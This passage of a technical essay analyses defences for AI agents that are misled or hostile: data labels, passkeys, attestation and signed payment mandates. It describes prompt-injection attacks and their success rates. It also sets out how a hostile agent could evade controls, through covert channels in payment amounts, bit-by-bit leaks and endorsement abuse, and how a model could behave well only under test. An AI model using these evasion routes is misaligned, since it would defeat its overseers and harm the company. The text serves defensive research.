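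In the worst case the company now loses €20,000 a month to firms on its own list, where before it could lose €300,000 to anybody. Those losses would still empty the account in fifteen months unless somebody outside the agent's reach noticed and stopped them. The grant should also name the suppliers' bank accounts as well as the firms. Otherwise the agent could persuade a clerk to change a supplier's account number, and the payment service would send the money to a thief and record the payment as permitted.

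### Following the data

A grant can't always name everything in advance. In another example, a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document, but Bob's address and the document's name are in a file of meeting notes. The assistant has to get both from the notes, which somebody may have tampered with.

Information-flow control deals with this by attaching labels to data and carrying them through every computation. *SPA* (2026) describes confidentiality labels, which keep sensitive data from people who aren't authorised to receive it, and integrity labels, which keep untrustworthy data from influencing actions that require trustworthy input.

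CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025, is a leading system of this type. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) explains how it developed from Willison's earlier proposal, which used two AI models. A privileged model planned the work and used the tools but never saw untrusted text, while a quarantined model read the untrusted text but had no tools. A hidden instruction could therefore never change the plan. But it could make the quarantined model return an attacker's address instead of the intended recipient's, and the privileged model would send the requested document to the attacker.

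CaMeL fixes this by tracking where each value came from. The privileged model receives only the user's request and writes a short program from it. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and queries the quarantined model for values such as Bob's address. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), every value carries a record of its sources and of who may read it. CaMeL's designers call these records capabilities, although they are labels on data, not tokens that confer a right. Before each tool call, a fixed policy checks the tool, its arguments and their labels, and allows or denies the call.

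In the example, the address is labeled as coming from the meeting notes, so a policy can block anything from being sent there. Willison mentions that the system can instead ask the user to approve an unknown address. But a worst-case reviewer could be persuaded to approve any address, so the policy would have to block the message without asking.

### What the labels cost

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, ran CaMeL three times on each of 16 banking tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection. With the policies off, it completed 67% of the runs using GPT-5.2 and 71% using MiMo-v2.5. With the policies on, it completed 37.5% with either model. In the runs with planted attacks, 5 of 622 attacks succeeded with the policies off and none of 588 succeeded with them on.

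The policies cut useful work by nearly half and stopped very few attacks. About two thirds of the benchmark's attacks needed tools that the plan for the user's task would never call, so separating the two models was enough to stop nearly all of them. But an attacker who knew the design would probably target the values the plan does use, which only the policies protect.

*Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) describes a more flexible system, which lets an AI model keep using tools after it reads untrusted text but uses labels to limit which ones. On AgentDojo's Slack tasks, this system and CaMeL both resisted all 105 attacks, even without policies. Garby and colleagues report that adding policies again reduced the number of tasks completed, from 15 of 21 to 8 for the newer system. CaMeL completed 7 with policies. Many of the remaining tasks required data flows that no secure policy would allow.

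Garby and colleagues built their own system, which has a stronger guarantee. Its interpreter labels every value, and the proof checker Lean has verified that if two runs differ only in their secrets, someone who sees only the public outputs can't tell them apart, except perhaps by whether a run finishes.

The proof matters because information-flow control is easy to get wrong. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL could leak whether a customer's bank balance was above some threshold. A program sets a variable to "rich" and changes it only if the balance is low. When the balance is high, the interpreter skips the change and never marks the variable as depending on the secret, so the program can send an email if the variable still reads "rich". They found a second leak in the loop that restarts a failed program. Whether a policy blocked an attempt reveals one bit about a secret, so a program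 that fails repeatedly can reveal the whole secret bit by bit.

Their agent, Randori, completed 75% of the banking runs with GPT-5.2 while enforcing its labels, and resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks across three models. It completed that many runs partly because of endorsement, which lets the plan mark a particular untrusted value as trusted before the agent has read anything untrusted. Both successful attacks exploited endorsement. The user had asked the agent to make whatever payment a text file specified, and the attacker had replaced the file. Without endorsement, the policies would have blocked that attack, but also the user's honest request. Removing endorsement cut completed runs from 75% to 62.5% with one model and from 65% to 54% with another.

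Something like endorsement seems hard to avoid, because labels spread. Once an agent has read a confidential price list, a cautious system treats everything the agent writes afterwards as confidential. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated this "label creep" in groups of agents that share a task. When 4 of a task's 20 tool calls involved sensitive data, the share of calls under the restrictive label was about 5 percentage points higher when messages went through one central agent than in an ideal layout. Linking agents directly reduced the spread, as did giving the sensitive tools to only a few of them. But even the ideal layout couldn't prevent label creep, and the researchers conclude that systems need some way of removing labels.

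*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) discusses letting a person authorise such exceptions. That makes the control depend on the person's judgment again, so a worst-case reviewer would remove any label the agent asked about. A fixed rule can replace some of these decisions. Garby and colleagues describe an agent that answers email and may use one word derived from an untrusted message, provided the word comes from a short fixed list. With $n$ words on the list, an attacker can influence at most $\log_2 n$ bits of each reply, or three bits with eight words. The same rule would let a hostile agent leak up to three bits of a secret in each reply, and a hundred replies would be enough to leak a strong password.

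### When the agent is the adversary

Most of this work assumes an honest agent that someone else is trying to mislead. An agent that pursues its own ends is a harder case, and not all of the protections work against it.

| Protection | Honest agent misled by what it reads | Agent that is itself the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Authority test | Effects stay within the grant | Effects stay within the grant, but the agent picks the most harmful ones |
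| Attenuated delegation | Other agents get no more than the original grant | The same |
| Planner kept away from untrusted text | Hidden instructions can't rewrite the plan | No protection, because the adversary writes the plan |
| Labels on data, without endorsement | Data can't flow where the policy forbids | The same for flows that the system tracks |
| Endorsement chosen by the planner | A limited risk, in the values the plan endorses | The agent endorses whatever it likes |

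The authority test and attenuation hold even if an adversary controls the AI model, because their proofs don't depend on the agent's intentions. But Wei and Xiong also consider an adversary who controls a service that the agent calls. Effects may then fall outside the grant, because the service can do things that its contract leaves out. Garby and colleagues have a result for labels that also covers a hostile model. If a plan contains no endorsements, and the trusted tools' developer labelled the data correctly and put the checks in the right places, even a fully compromised model can do nothing that those tools forbid. CaMeL's leak about the bank balance is more serious when the planner is hostile, because an honest planner has no reason to write such a strange program.

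A hostile agent can also use covert channels, which Wei and Xiong exclude from their guarantees. Suppose one of the purchasing agent's eight suppliers is an accomplice. The agent may pay it any amount from €0.01 to €1,000, which makes 100,000 possible amounts, so each payment can carry about 16.6 bits. Sixteen payments, totalling around €8,000, could send the supplier a 256-bit cryptographic key that the agent had read. Every payment would pass the authority test. Cautious labelling could prevent this by treating as secret every amount the agent chose after reading the key, but then the agent couldn't pay anyone.

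*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to several agents that communicate, warns that the classical methods of finding and narrowing such channels may not be enough as agents become more strategic. Its design also lets untrusted data choose between branches of the plan. If the planner is honest, every branch is something the user might have wanted, but a hostile planner could include a harmful branch and wait for a message that triggers it.

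Effect contracts are a weak point with either kind of agent. People have to infer the contracts for other companies' services from documentation, code analysis and observed behaviour, and Wei and Xiong admit that a wrong contract breaks the guarantee silently. They tie each contract to one version of a service, so that a contract for version 3 never authorises a call to version 4. But the service reports which version it is running, and a compromised service could report the wrong one. Many services lack even basic safeguards. Wei and Xiong cite a 2026 survey that found 7,973 live servers offering tools to agents over the internet, about 41% of which required no authentication.

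### What deployed systems lack

Nobody has yet run Wei and Xiong's model as a whole. When they compared it with 55 recent systems, none covered all its parts. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) reviewed 21 proposals, mostly from academic research, for letting users set an agent's permissions. They also tested five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June 2026.

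Eleven of the 21 proposals state their rules in a formal language, and twelve enforce them without relying on an AI's judgment, although three of those twelve rely on the user's judgment instead. None comes with a proof that its enforcement software works correctly. (Garby and colleagues' system, which isn't among the 21, has such a proof, but only for tools simulated inside it.) All but one of the proposals assume that the agent and its provider are benign. Their designers planned for an agent that makes mistakes or falls for hidden instructions, so they may never have asked what a hostile agent could do with its permissions.

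The commercial agents relied less on permissions fixed in advance. Four of the five asked the user to approve actions at least some of the time, and the usual alternative was an AI reviewer that users could barely inspect or control. The Claude chatbot sometimes approved actions itself, such as creating a draft email, even under a setting called "Needs approval". Once users gave Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, access to a folder, they could not withdraw it during that session. ChatGPT's agent mode, which operates a remote browser, had no permission settings for that browser.

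Michael and Roesner could judge these products only from the outside, and their makers may have changed them since. But a company could not have used the settings the researchers found to give its purchasing agent fixed permissions. The company would have done better to set its supplier list and budgets in its payment service or bank account, where neither the agent nor its maker decides whether a payment goes through.

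## Can tying credentials to their proper destination protect people who have been deceived?

A payment service with fixed limits still has to verify who is sending it instructions. If an agent persuades someone in finance to hand over a login, the agent or an accomplice can act with that person's powers. A worst-case reviewer would use those powers for the agent anyway, but a stolen login also works at night and after the employee has realised the mistake.

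The usual way to steal a login is phishing, in which a fake page imitates a real one and collects what people type. Microsoft's *World Passkey Day* (2026) reports click rates of up to 54% for AI-powered phishing campaigns. NIST's definition of phishing resistance requires protection that doesn't depend on the person's vigilance. It applies whether the person reached the fake page through a search result, an email or an hour of conversation with a persuasive AI. The login method has to keep secrets and valid responses from reaching an impostor in a usable form, even if the person wants to hand them over.

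One-time codes fail this test because nothing in the digits ties them to a particular site or session. If a user reads a code from a phone and types it into an impostor's page, the impostor can enter it on the real site before it expires. NIST rules out every method in which people type in a code, whether it comes by text message, from an app or from a printed list. It has also stopped accepting a method in which the user compares two codes and taps "approve". Attackers had sent people so many requests that some approved one just to stop the requests.

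### How a passkey login works

WebAuthn, the web's standard for phishing-resistant logins, replaces the typed code with a digital signature. Its current version is the World Wide Web Consortium's *Web Authentication* (2026). The user's phone, laptop or USB security key holds a private key that signs messages, and the website stores the matching public key, which can only check signatures. This kind of credential is commonly called a passkey.

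A passkey depends on origin binding, which means tying a credential cryptographically to one verified website or service so that it cannot be used for another. When a user registers at bank.example, the device creates a key pair for that name alone, and the bank stores the public key with the user's account. Each later login has four steps:

1. The bank's server sends the browser a challenge, a fresh random number that should be at least 16 bytes long.
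2. The browser adds the address of the page it is showing. The login software company WorkOS explains that the browser takes this address from its own navigation record and that scripts on the page can't override it.
3. The device finds the key for that site, asks the user for a touch, fingerprint or PIN, and signs.
4. The server checks that the challenge is the one it sent, that the address and site name are its own, and that the signature matches the stored public key.

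Let $a$ be the device's data, which includes a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of the site's name, and let $c$ be the browser's record of the challenge and the address. The signature is

$$\sigma = \mathrm{Sign}_{k}\big(a \,\|\, H(c)\big)$$

where $k$ is the private key for that site, $H$ is the hash function and $\|$ joins the two pieces. Anyone who changes the name, the address or the challenge changes the signed message, so $\sigma$ no longer matches it. The user supplies only consent, and never sees or types anything that would work on another site.

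### A convinced user at a lookalike address

Suppose the purchasing agent has persuaded a finance clerk that the company's bank has moved to bank-secure.example, a site an accomplice runs. The clerk has no doubts and follows every instruction on the page.

| What the accomplice tries | What happens |
|---|---|
| Forwards the bank's real challenge and requests a login for bank.example | The browser refuses, because it is showing a page from another address |
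| Requests a login for bank-secure.example | The device has no key for that name |
| Has the clerk create a passkey for bank-secure.example and sends its signature to the bank | The bank rejects it, because the site name is wrong and the public key is unknown |
| Sends the bank a signature from an earlier login | The bank rejects it, because the challenge is out of date |
| Asks the clerk for the PIN by telephone | The PIN only unlocks the clerk's own device |

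OSV's *GHSA-22w3-693w-x895*, an entry in a public database of software flaws, describes the browser's refusal and the server's rejection of a changed name. These checks overlap on purpose, as W3C tells servers to check the address themselves in case a faulty device signs for the wrong site.

The clerk can't produce a bank login that works from the lookalike page, so the agent can't get one by persuasion. This holds only if the browser is genuine. A fake browser could report that it was showing bank.example, and the device would sign. A worst-case clerk would install such a browser if asked, so the guarantee requires a computer on which the clerk can't install software. The trusted base then includes the administrators who decide what runs on that computer.

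The bank's own web staff must also be trusted, because malicious code on the genuine site can defeat all of these protections. The 2026 standard gives them another way to weaken the binding. PPC Land's *WebAuthn Level 3 lets one passkey cover at least five related domains* explains that a site can now publish a list of other domains that may use its passkeys. Someone who could edit both that list and the server's list of accepted addresses could add the lookalike to each.

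### Binding to a name or to a connection

WebAuthn uses what NIST calls verifier name binding, which ties the signature to the site's domain name. The browser confirms the name using a certificate from a certificate authority, an organisation that vouches for who controls a domain. If the accomplice obtained a false certificate for bank.example and diverted the clerk's internet traffic, the browser would accept the fake site as the real one. The accomplice could then relay the bank's challenge and get a valid signature.

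Channel binding prevents this by tying the signature to one encrypted connection. An accomplice in the middle has one connection to the clerk and another to the bank, each with its own identifier, so a signature made for the first fails on the second. The identity cards that US federal staff use to log in work this way. NIST considers channel binding more secure but accepts both methods.

The choice between name binding and channel binding affects who must be trustworthy when the attacker is a persuasive AI. The AI might persuade someone at a certificate authority to issue it a false certificate, which could help it relay a login under name binding but not under channel binding.

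### One campaign, two companies

Binding logins to the right site protected the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare (2022) when attackers fooled three of its employees in July 2022. At least 76 employees received text messages within a minute, linking to a copy of the company's login page at cloudflare-okta.com, a domain the attackers had registered less than 40 minutes earlier. Three employees entered their usernames and passwords, which the page immediately sent to the attackers. The page was also built to ask for a one-time code, which the attackers could have relayed in the same way. But Cloudflare required a physical security key, bound to the real site, for every application. The attackers tried to log in with the correct passwords but could not meet the key requirement, and Cloudflare confirmed that they had compromised none of its systems.

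Similar messages worked at Twilio, which provides text messaging and phone verification to other companies. Twilio's *Incident Report* (2022) says that attackers sent hundreds of texts to current and former employees that month, and that "some" employees entered their credentials. The attackers used the credentials to get into internal tools, affecting 209 business customers and 93 users of Authy, Twilio's login-code app. One of those customers was the messaging app Signal, which relied on Twilio to verify phone numbers. Signal's *Twilio Incident* reports that 1,900 of its users were affected, although the attackers had fooled Twilio's staff, not the users. SecurityWeek reports that the campaign hit more than 130 organisations. Twilio later gave all its employees security keys.

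The contrast is suggestive, but it isn't a controlled comparison, because the companies differed in more than their keys. Within three minutes of the first message, Cloudflare's security team had verified that company devices were blocking the fake site, and the hosting provider took it down 34 minutes later. Twilio faced several fake domains, and it doesn't say how many employees the attackers deceived or what second factor those employees used. Cloudflare also sells some of the products it credits with stopping the attack. The failed logins at Cloudflare are better evidence than the contrast, because the attackers already had the right passwords and failed at the step where the design is meant to stop them.

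### Results from larger deployments

Google began requiring all employees to use security keys in early 2017. It told KrebsOnSecurity (2018) that, as of July 2018, nobody had successfully phished the work account of any of its more than 85,000 employees since the change. Google had no comparison group and could count only the takeovers it knew about, but this is still a long time for such a large target to go without one.

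*Evaluating Login Challenges as a Defense Against Account Takeover* (Doerfler, Marincenko and colleagues, 2019) measured how often various login checks stopped real attacks on Google accounts in early 2018. Some came from ordinary phishers and others from attackers targeting a particular victim.

| Login check | Phishing attempts stopped | Targeted attacks stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Code by text message | 96% (±1) | 76% (±6) |
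| Prompt on the user's phone | 99% (±1) | 90% (±9) |
| Security key | 100% (±28) | 2 of 2 |

Very few of these attackers faced a security key, so the margin of error is huge. The figures are compatible with a key that stops only 72% of phishing, which would make it less effective than a text message. The case for keys therefore rests mostly on how they work and on Google's experience with its own staff.

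Text messages stopped far fewer attacks when attackers had chosen specific victims and could spend more time on each, as a persuasive AI could with everybody. Doerfler and colleagues think phone prompts did better than texts because the prompts show the login's location and device type, so the owner may notice something wrong. That advantage depends on the owner's judgement, and a worst-case reviewer would approve the login anyway.

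Security keys are also less convenient. Google users with two-factor login completed 67% of security-key checks, compared with 82% of text-message checks. Nearly everyone who tried to use a key succeeded, so those who didn't complete the check may not have had their key with them. Companies therefore like to keep a weaker alternative available, and an attacker can ask for that instead. *The State of Passkeys* (2026), published by the FIDO Alliance, the industry group that promotes passkeys, reports that 57% of organisations that have introduced them still rely on phishable methods for their main daily sign-in. Microsoft says it has eliminated the weaker methods internally and that phishing-resistant login covers 99.6% of its users and devices. That figure doesn't measure how many attacks succeeded.

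### An agent that is already logged in

A passkey keeps outsiders from logging in, but an agent working in a person's browser may already be logged in to that person's mail and bank accounts. Browsers have a same-origin policy that normally stops code from one site from reading another site's data. Agents have to cross this boundary to be useful, for example to read a recipe on one site and order the ingredients on another. A hidden instruction in the recipe could then direct the agent to open the person's mail.

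*Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes Google's answer, Agent Origin Sets. For each session, Chrome is designed to keep one list of origins that the agent may only read and another of origins where it may also click and type. Content from other origins never reaches the AI model, and data the agent has read can go only to origins on the second list. Since a web address can carry stolen data, a fixed check also restricts addresses written by the model to known, public ones. When Parker wrote in December 2025, Google had built a simpler version that tracked only the second list. In August 2026, *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026) described the same principle to business customers, under which the agent is limited to origins strictly relevant to its task.

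Chrome enforces the lists mechanically, but an AI model still decides which sites are relevant enough to include. Google isolates this model from untrusted web content, so a malicious page can't influence it directly. That protects an honest agent from hidden instructions much better than letting the agent choose its own sites. But the protection still depends on the model's judgement, and Parker reports no error rate for it. A hostile agent might get a harmful site approved by choosing one that looks relevant.

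Chrome also asks the user to confirm before the agent visits a banking site or signs in with a saved password, and it tries to ask before a payment. These confirmations don't stop an agent whose user agrees to everything. But the model has no direct access to saved passwords, so a user who is persuaded to approve a sign-in doesn't reveal the password to the model by doing so.

The company with the purchasing agent could avoid the relevance judgement by setting a fixed list of sites itself. The agent's browser would open only the eight suppliers' sites, and someone the agent can't reach would maintain the list. The agent then couldn't use a new supplier's site, however good its reasons. A fixed list is still less precise than a grant, because a webmail site on it would let the agent write to anyone.

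### Tokens for one service and one holder

Agents also connect to services directly, using access tokens, which are data that a service accepts as proof of permission. The simplest tokens work for anyone with a copy, so an agent that persuades an engineer to paste one into a chat can use it immediately. Two restrictions make this harder.

With an audience restriction, the issuer signs a token that names the only service where it is valid. NIST counts signed login statements with this restriction as phishing-resistant when they come from a digital wallet on the user's device, because an impostor who receives one can't use it at the real service. With holder binding, the token also contains a public key, and the service requires a fresh signature from the matching private key.

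A company might give its agent a token for the payment service. If the token has only an audience restriction, a thief who copies it can't use it at the payroll service but can still make payments. If it also has holder binding, the thief needs the agent's private key as well. The company can keep that key in hardware that prevents copying, so even an administrator whom the agent has persuaded can't send a copy to an outsider.

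Neither restriction controls what the legitimate holder does. A thief who can talk to the agent could persuade it to make the payments itself, up to the limit the payment service enforces.

### What a deceived person can still authorise

Origin binding ensures only that the person is dealing with the right site. If an agent convinces a clerk that a supplier has changed its bank account, the clerk can pass every login check at the genuine bank and still pay a thief. Signing the payment details as well as the login is a separate protection. Deception can also take place on the screen. W3C warns of attackers who lay their own display over a genuine site, so that a person who thinks they are clicking on one thing buys something or transfers money.

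Consent abuse works in a similar way. Many services let users give outside applications access to their mail or files. An attacker creates an application with a harmless name and sends the victim a link to the service's real permission page. The address is correct, the passkey works, and the victim clicks "allow". The service then issues the application its own token, so the attacker doesn't need to steal the victim's login. An employer can prevent this by letting staff connect only applications on an approved list, as long as the agent can't reach anyone who can add to it.

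Creating or replacing credentials is another weak point. The attackers who broke into Twilio registered additional devices to the Authy accounts they had accessed. People who lose their devices need a way to regain access, often through a help desk whose staff decide whether to believe the caller. Microsoft notes that attackers impersonate users and request new credentials. In the worst-case analysis, a help-desk employee who can reset any account has the combined powers of everyone in the company. If the agent can telephone that employee, all of those powers count towards $R$, even if every login uses a passkey.

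Microsoft now offers business customers a recovery process based on a government identity document and a face scan, and will stop accepting security questions for password resets in January 2027. The decision then no longer depends on what the caller says, but the automated check can make mistakes. For comparison, NIST recommends that biometric systems used for login accept fewer than 7% of attempts to fool them with a fake. The agent can also persuade the account's real owner to pass the check and then register an accomplice's device.

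A simpler precaution is to reduce the need for recovery. W3C recommends registering several passkeys for each account, so that losing one device doesn't lock the user out. The company could give each finance employee two security keys, keep the second in a safe, and remove the help desk's power to reset those accounts. An employee who lost both keys would be locked out until someone beyond the agent's reach could issue another, even if the employee was telling the truth and had an urgent payment to make.

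## What can cryptographic attestation prove, and what is left for a person to judge?

An attestation is a signed, machine-checkable statement about which device, program or person produced something. The signature in a passkey login covers a web address and a random number, so it shows only that somebody with the right device logged in to the right site. People and machines can also sign a program, an invoice or the details of a payment. Attestations can expose some of a persuasive agent's lies, such as a false claim that the finance director has approved an invoice.

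Attestation uses hashes and digital signatures, as a passkey login does. Changing one character of a file changes its hash, and nobody has a practical way to find two files with the same hash. A valid signature on a file's hash therefore shows that someone with the private key signed that exact file, but not that its contents are true.

### How a machine proves what it is running

Remote attestation lets one computer check which program another has loaded. It usually relies on a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that even the machine's own operating system cannot read or alter. Suppose the company's payment service should take orders only from the version of the purchasing agent's software that the company has tested. The check has four steps:

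1. As the agent's machine loads the software into the protected area, the hardware computes its hash, called the measurement.
2. The payment service sends the machine a nonce, a fresh random number like the challenge in a passkey login.
3. The hardware signs the measurement and the nonce with a key that it keeps to itself.
4. A checking program verifies the signature using the chip maker's certificate and compares the measurement with the expected value.

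If $m$ is the measurement, $n$ the nonce and $k$ the hardware's key, the machine returns

$$\sigma = \mathrm{Sign}_k(m \,\|\, n)$$

and the check succeeds only if $\sigma$ is valid, $n$ is the nonce just sent, and $m$ equals the expected value $m^*$. As *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) explains, the nonce stops anyone from replaying an old report.

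*RFC 9334*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, names the roles in this exchange. It is a consensus document of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet. An agent might reach the people behind each role.

| Role | In the example | What could happen if the agent persuades the people behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | The machine that runs the agent | They load other software, but the measurement reveals it |
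| Verifier | The checking program | It accepts any report |
| Relying party | The payment service | It stops asking for reports |
| Endorser | The chip maker, which vouches for the hardware's key | It vouches for fake hardware |
| Reference value provider | The publisher of the expected measurement | It lists a harmful program as approved |
| Policy owners | The administrators who decide which results are acceptable | They waive the check |

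All of these people except the attester's operators belong to the trusted base. The payment service must also refuse orders automatically when the check fails. If it only showed a clerk a warning, the agent could persuade the clerk to ignore it.

### Which model and code are running

Customers of an AI service usually have to take the provider's word for which model they are using and whether its safety filter is on. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to check the filter. The hardware measures a published program that contains the filter, and the developer's private agent then runs inside that program. For each answer, the hardware signs the program's measurement together with a hash of the question and the answer. The user can check this without seeing how the agent works.

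The researchers changed the filter's code in 10 trials, the signed report in 100 and the answer in another 100, and the check caught every change. Running the system in protected hardware made filtering and answering 25% to 38% slower. The server cost about 18 times as much per hour as a small ordinary one that could run the same agent.

Cryptographic attestation can expose a false claim that the content filter checked an answer, but it can't prove that the answer is safe. Llama Guard 3, the filter used in the experiments, caught only 54% of the unsafe examples, and a dishonest developer can study the published code to find harmful answers that pass. Jin and colleagues therefore warn against advertising their proof as a proof of safety.

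A similar method can identify the model itself. The system in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) hashes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, once at startup. It then signs a statement that ties this hash to the input, the fixed instructions and the output. A provider can't substitute a cheaper or altered model without changing the hash. The signed statement is needed to link the model to the output because, as *Verifiable and Confidential DNN Inference on Low-End Edge Devices* (2026) points out, ordinary attestation covers the installed software but not what it computes.

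A matching hash is less informative for an AI model than for ordinary software. An engineer can work out what a short program will do by reading it, but nobody can yet read a large model's weights well enough to rule out hidden aims, so evidence about its behaviour has to come mostly from tests. *Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a protocol in which protected hardware runs a set of tests on a model and signs the score together with the model's hash. Each later answer can then carry evidence that it came from the model with that score. People still have to judge whether the tests measured the right things. The hash also can't expose a model that behaves well only during tests, because it stays the same afterwards.

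Large AI services don't generally offer such evidence yet. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that Google and Amazon sell the protected hardware, but neither Google's Vertex AI nor Amazon's Bedrock lets customers require it when they query a model. It estimates that providers could comply within two to three years if a regulator demanded it.

### Where a file or program came from

If each of the purchasing agent's suppliers registers a public key with the payment service and signs its invoices, an accomplice can't pass off a forged invoice as a real supplier's, however convincing it looks. But the signature doesn't show that the price is fair or that the goods arrived. Similarly, the C2PA standard attaches a signed record of a picture's origin and edits, but a genuine photograph of a delivered crate doesn't show what is inside.

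A further difficulty with software is that people read source code, while computers run a compiled version of it. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for routers, the services through which many agents reach AI models. A router handles every message in readable form, so a dishonest operator can steal passwords from the traffic or alter the commands a model sends back. For example, the operator could replace the name of a software package with the name of a malicious lookalike, which the agent would then install.

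Xie and colleagues put a router's message-handling code, 851 lines in all, into protected hardware. Anyone can compile the published source by a fixed recipe and should get the same measurement that the hardware reports. A public log that allows additions but no deletions records each version. The user's software sends nothing until the measurement matches. All four attacks they tested succeeded against an ordinary router and failed against the protected one. The protected router added about six milliseconds to each request.

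The proof shows that the router runs the published code, but someone still has to decide whether that code is harmless. In a small trial with ten planted faults, one AI coding agent found eight and another found all ten. If the company uses an AI for this audit, it depends on that AI's judgement. But the audit happens once for each version, before the router handles any messages, so the purchasing agent cannot influence it unless it can reach the auditor.

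A company that accepts whatever a trusted supplier publishes has a weaker guarantee than one that accepts only a version it has examined. Attackers can take over the supplier's systems and send harmful code from the genuine source, as they did in the attack on the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit.

### Valid signatures on the wrong transaction

On 21 February 2025, attackers stole more than $1.4 billion in cryptocurrency from a reserve wallet at Bybit, in the largest theft of its kind. Withdrawals from the wallet required signatures from at least three people. *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) explains how the attackers got those signatures.

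Bybit's signers reviewed transactions on a web page run by the wallet company Safe{Wallet}. The attackers broke into a Safe{Wallet} developer's computer and used it to alter the page's code. Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* cites a report that they got in by social engineering, which means deceiving people to gain access. The page kept working normally for everyone else. When Bybit's signers opened what looked like a routine transfer, the page sent their signing devices a different transaction that gave the attackers control of the wallet. The signers approved it with valid signatures.

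The signing devices did not solve the problem, because the important details weren't in a form people could easily read. One changed setting could have revealed that the transaction was illegitimate, but Rivas and colleagues note that Bybit had approved a legitimate transaction with the same setting that January.

A safe approval needs a match between the action that the person sees, $s$, the action that the person signs, $t$, and the action that the system carries out, $e$:

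$$s = t = e$$

The signature check guarantees that the transaction signed is the one executed ($t = e$), and at Bybit it worked. Nothing guaranteed that the signers saw the transaction they were signing ($s = t$). Because all three signers relied on the same altered page, they gave little more protection than one. An approval needs a display that the attacker can't control and that shows the action in words the signer understands.

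In *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack*, which relies partly on guesses about Bybit's arrangements, Trail of Bits recommends that signers recompute each transaction's hash on a separate secure computer and compare it with the one on their device. This would expose a swapped transaction, but only if the signers do it carefully every time. Trail of Bits also suggests restricting where the wallet can send money, which doesn't depend on anyone's care. Rivas and colleagues similarly think a service that checks each transaction against fixed policies might have prevented the theft.

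### Approving one amount to one payee

European payment law already requires banks to tie many online approvals to a specific payment. *Security Measures for the Application of Strong Customer Authentication* sets out this rule, called dynamic linking. The bank must tell the payer the amount and the payee, and the code that authorises the payment must work only for those two details. For a batch of payments, the code must cover the total and the specified payees. The bank must also protect the information on the payer's screen from tampering. Bybit's signatures were also specific to one transaction, but Bybit lacked the protected display.

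The company could apply the same rule to its purchasing agent. If a reviewer's approval were only a "yes" in a chat window, the agent could show an invoice for €480 from the paper supplier and use the approval to pay €48,000 to someone else. Instead, the payment service could send the order it is about to carry out to a small device on the reviewer's desk. The device would show the payee, the account number and the amount, and sign exactly those details together with a unique payment number, so nobody could use the approval twice. The payee's name should come from the company's own records, because the agent could otherwise label an accomplice's account "Tax Office".

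This protects ordinary reviewers from approving something they never saw. A worst-case reviewer would read the correct details and sign anyway, so binding the approval doesn't shrink the set of possible outcomes $R$ when the agent can reach the reviewer. The guarantee is that the agent can't forge, alter or reuse the approval of people it can't reach. An agent could phone a clerk in the finance director's voice and convince the clerk that the director had agreed, but if the rules require the director's signature, the payment service won't pay without it.

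### Signed mandates for shopping agents

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, uses signed approvals to let agents shop on people's behalf. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines two kinds. A Checkout Mandate shows the merchant that the agent may buy a particular basket of goods, and a Payment Mandate shows the payment companies that the agent may pay for that basket. Both contain a hash of the merchant's signed offer. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026) explains that a Payment Mandate therefore fails verification if it is moved to another purchase.

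The user approves a purchase on a "Trusted Surface", a screen that must run on ordinary fixed code with no AI. If the user won't be present, they can sign constraints in advance, such as permitted payees and a price range, which work much like a grant. The agent then signs the final purchase with its own key, and the merchant and payment companies check the purchase against the constraints.

AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection and that every agent is a potential attacker. It relies on the constraints to limit the damage, but the limit on repeat purchases is weak. The protocol forbids an agent to make a second purchase under the same constraints unless the first was rejected. A hostile agent would ignore that rule, and the protocol permits payment companies to refuse the extra purchases but doesn't require them to. A user who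 signs a €100 limit could therefore lose several times that amount, unless a company in the chain chooses to track the purchases and refuse the extra ones.

Even a perfectly enforced mandate can authorise a bad purchase. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026) points out that AP2 checks the cryptography but not whether the information behind a mandate is trustworthy. Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, tested this with a sample AP2 agent whose mandates contained no constraints. They hid three kinds of attack in merchants' product descriptions and tried them against the small Gemini models that AP2's sample agents use.

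| What the merchant's text does | Success rate | What their defence does |
|---|---|---|
| Tells the agent to fetch another customer's payment details | 90% | Blocks it, because the agent can no longer name a customer |
| Tells the agent to alter the basket, for example by adding an item | 56% | Blocks it, by comparing the basket with the listing |
| Falsely claims, for example, that the cheaper product is discontinued | 73.3% | Asks the user to confirm the dearer product |

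The defence stopped the first two attacks without blocking any honest purchases, because both leave a mismatch that a program can detect. The third attack leaves no mismatch, since the user buys a real product at its listed price and every signature is correct. It worked to some extent on all seventeen Google models tested, but succeeded only 1.2% of the time on one model from another company.

Asking the user to confirm a purchase helps if they will look up the cheaper product, but a user who believes the merchant's claim will confirm it, as a worst-case reviewer always would. A price limit in the signed constraints is more dependable, though the user could still overpay without exceeding it.

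### Physical attacks on trusted hardware

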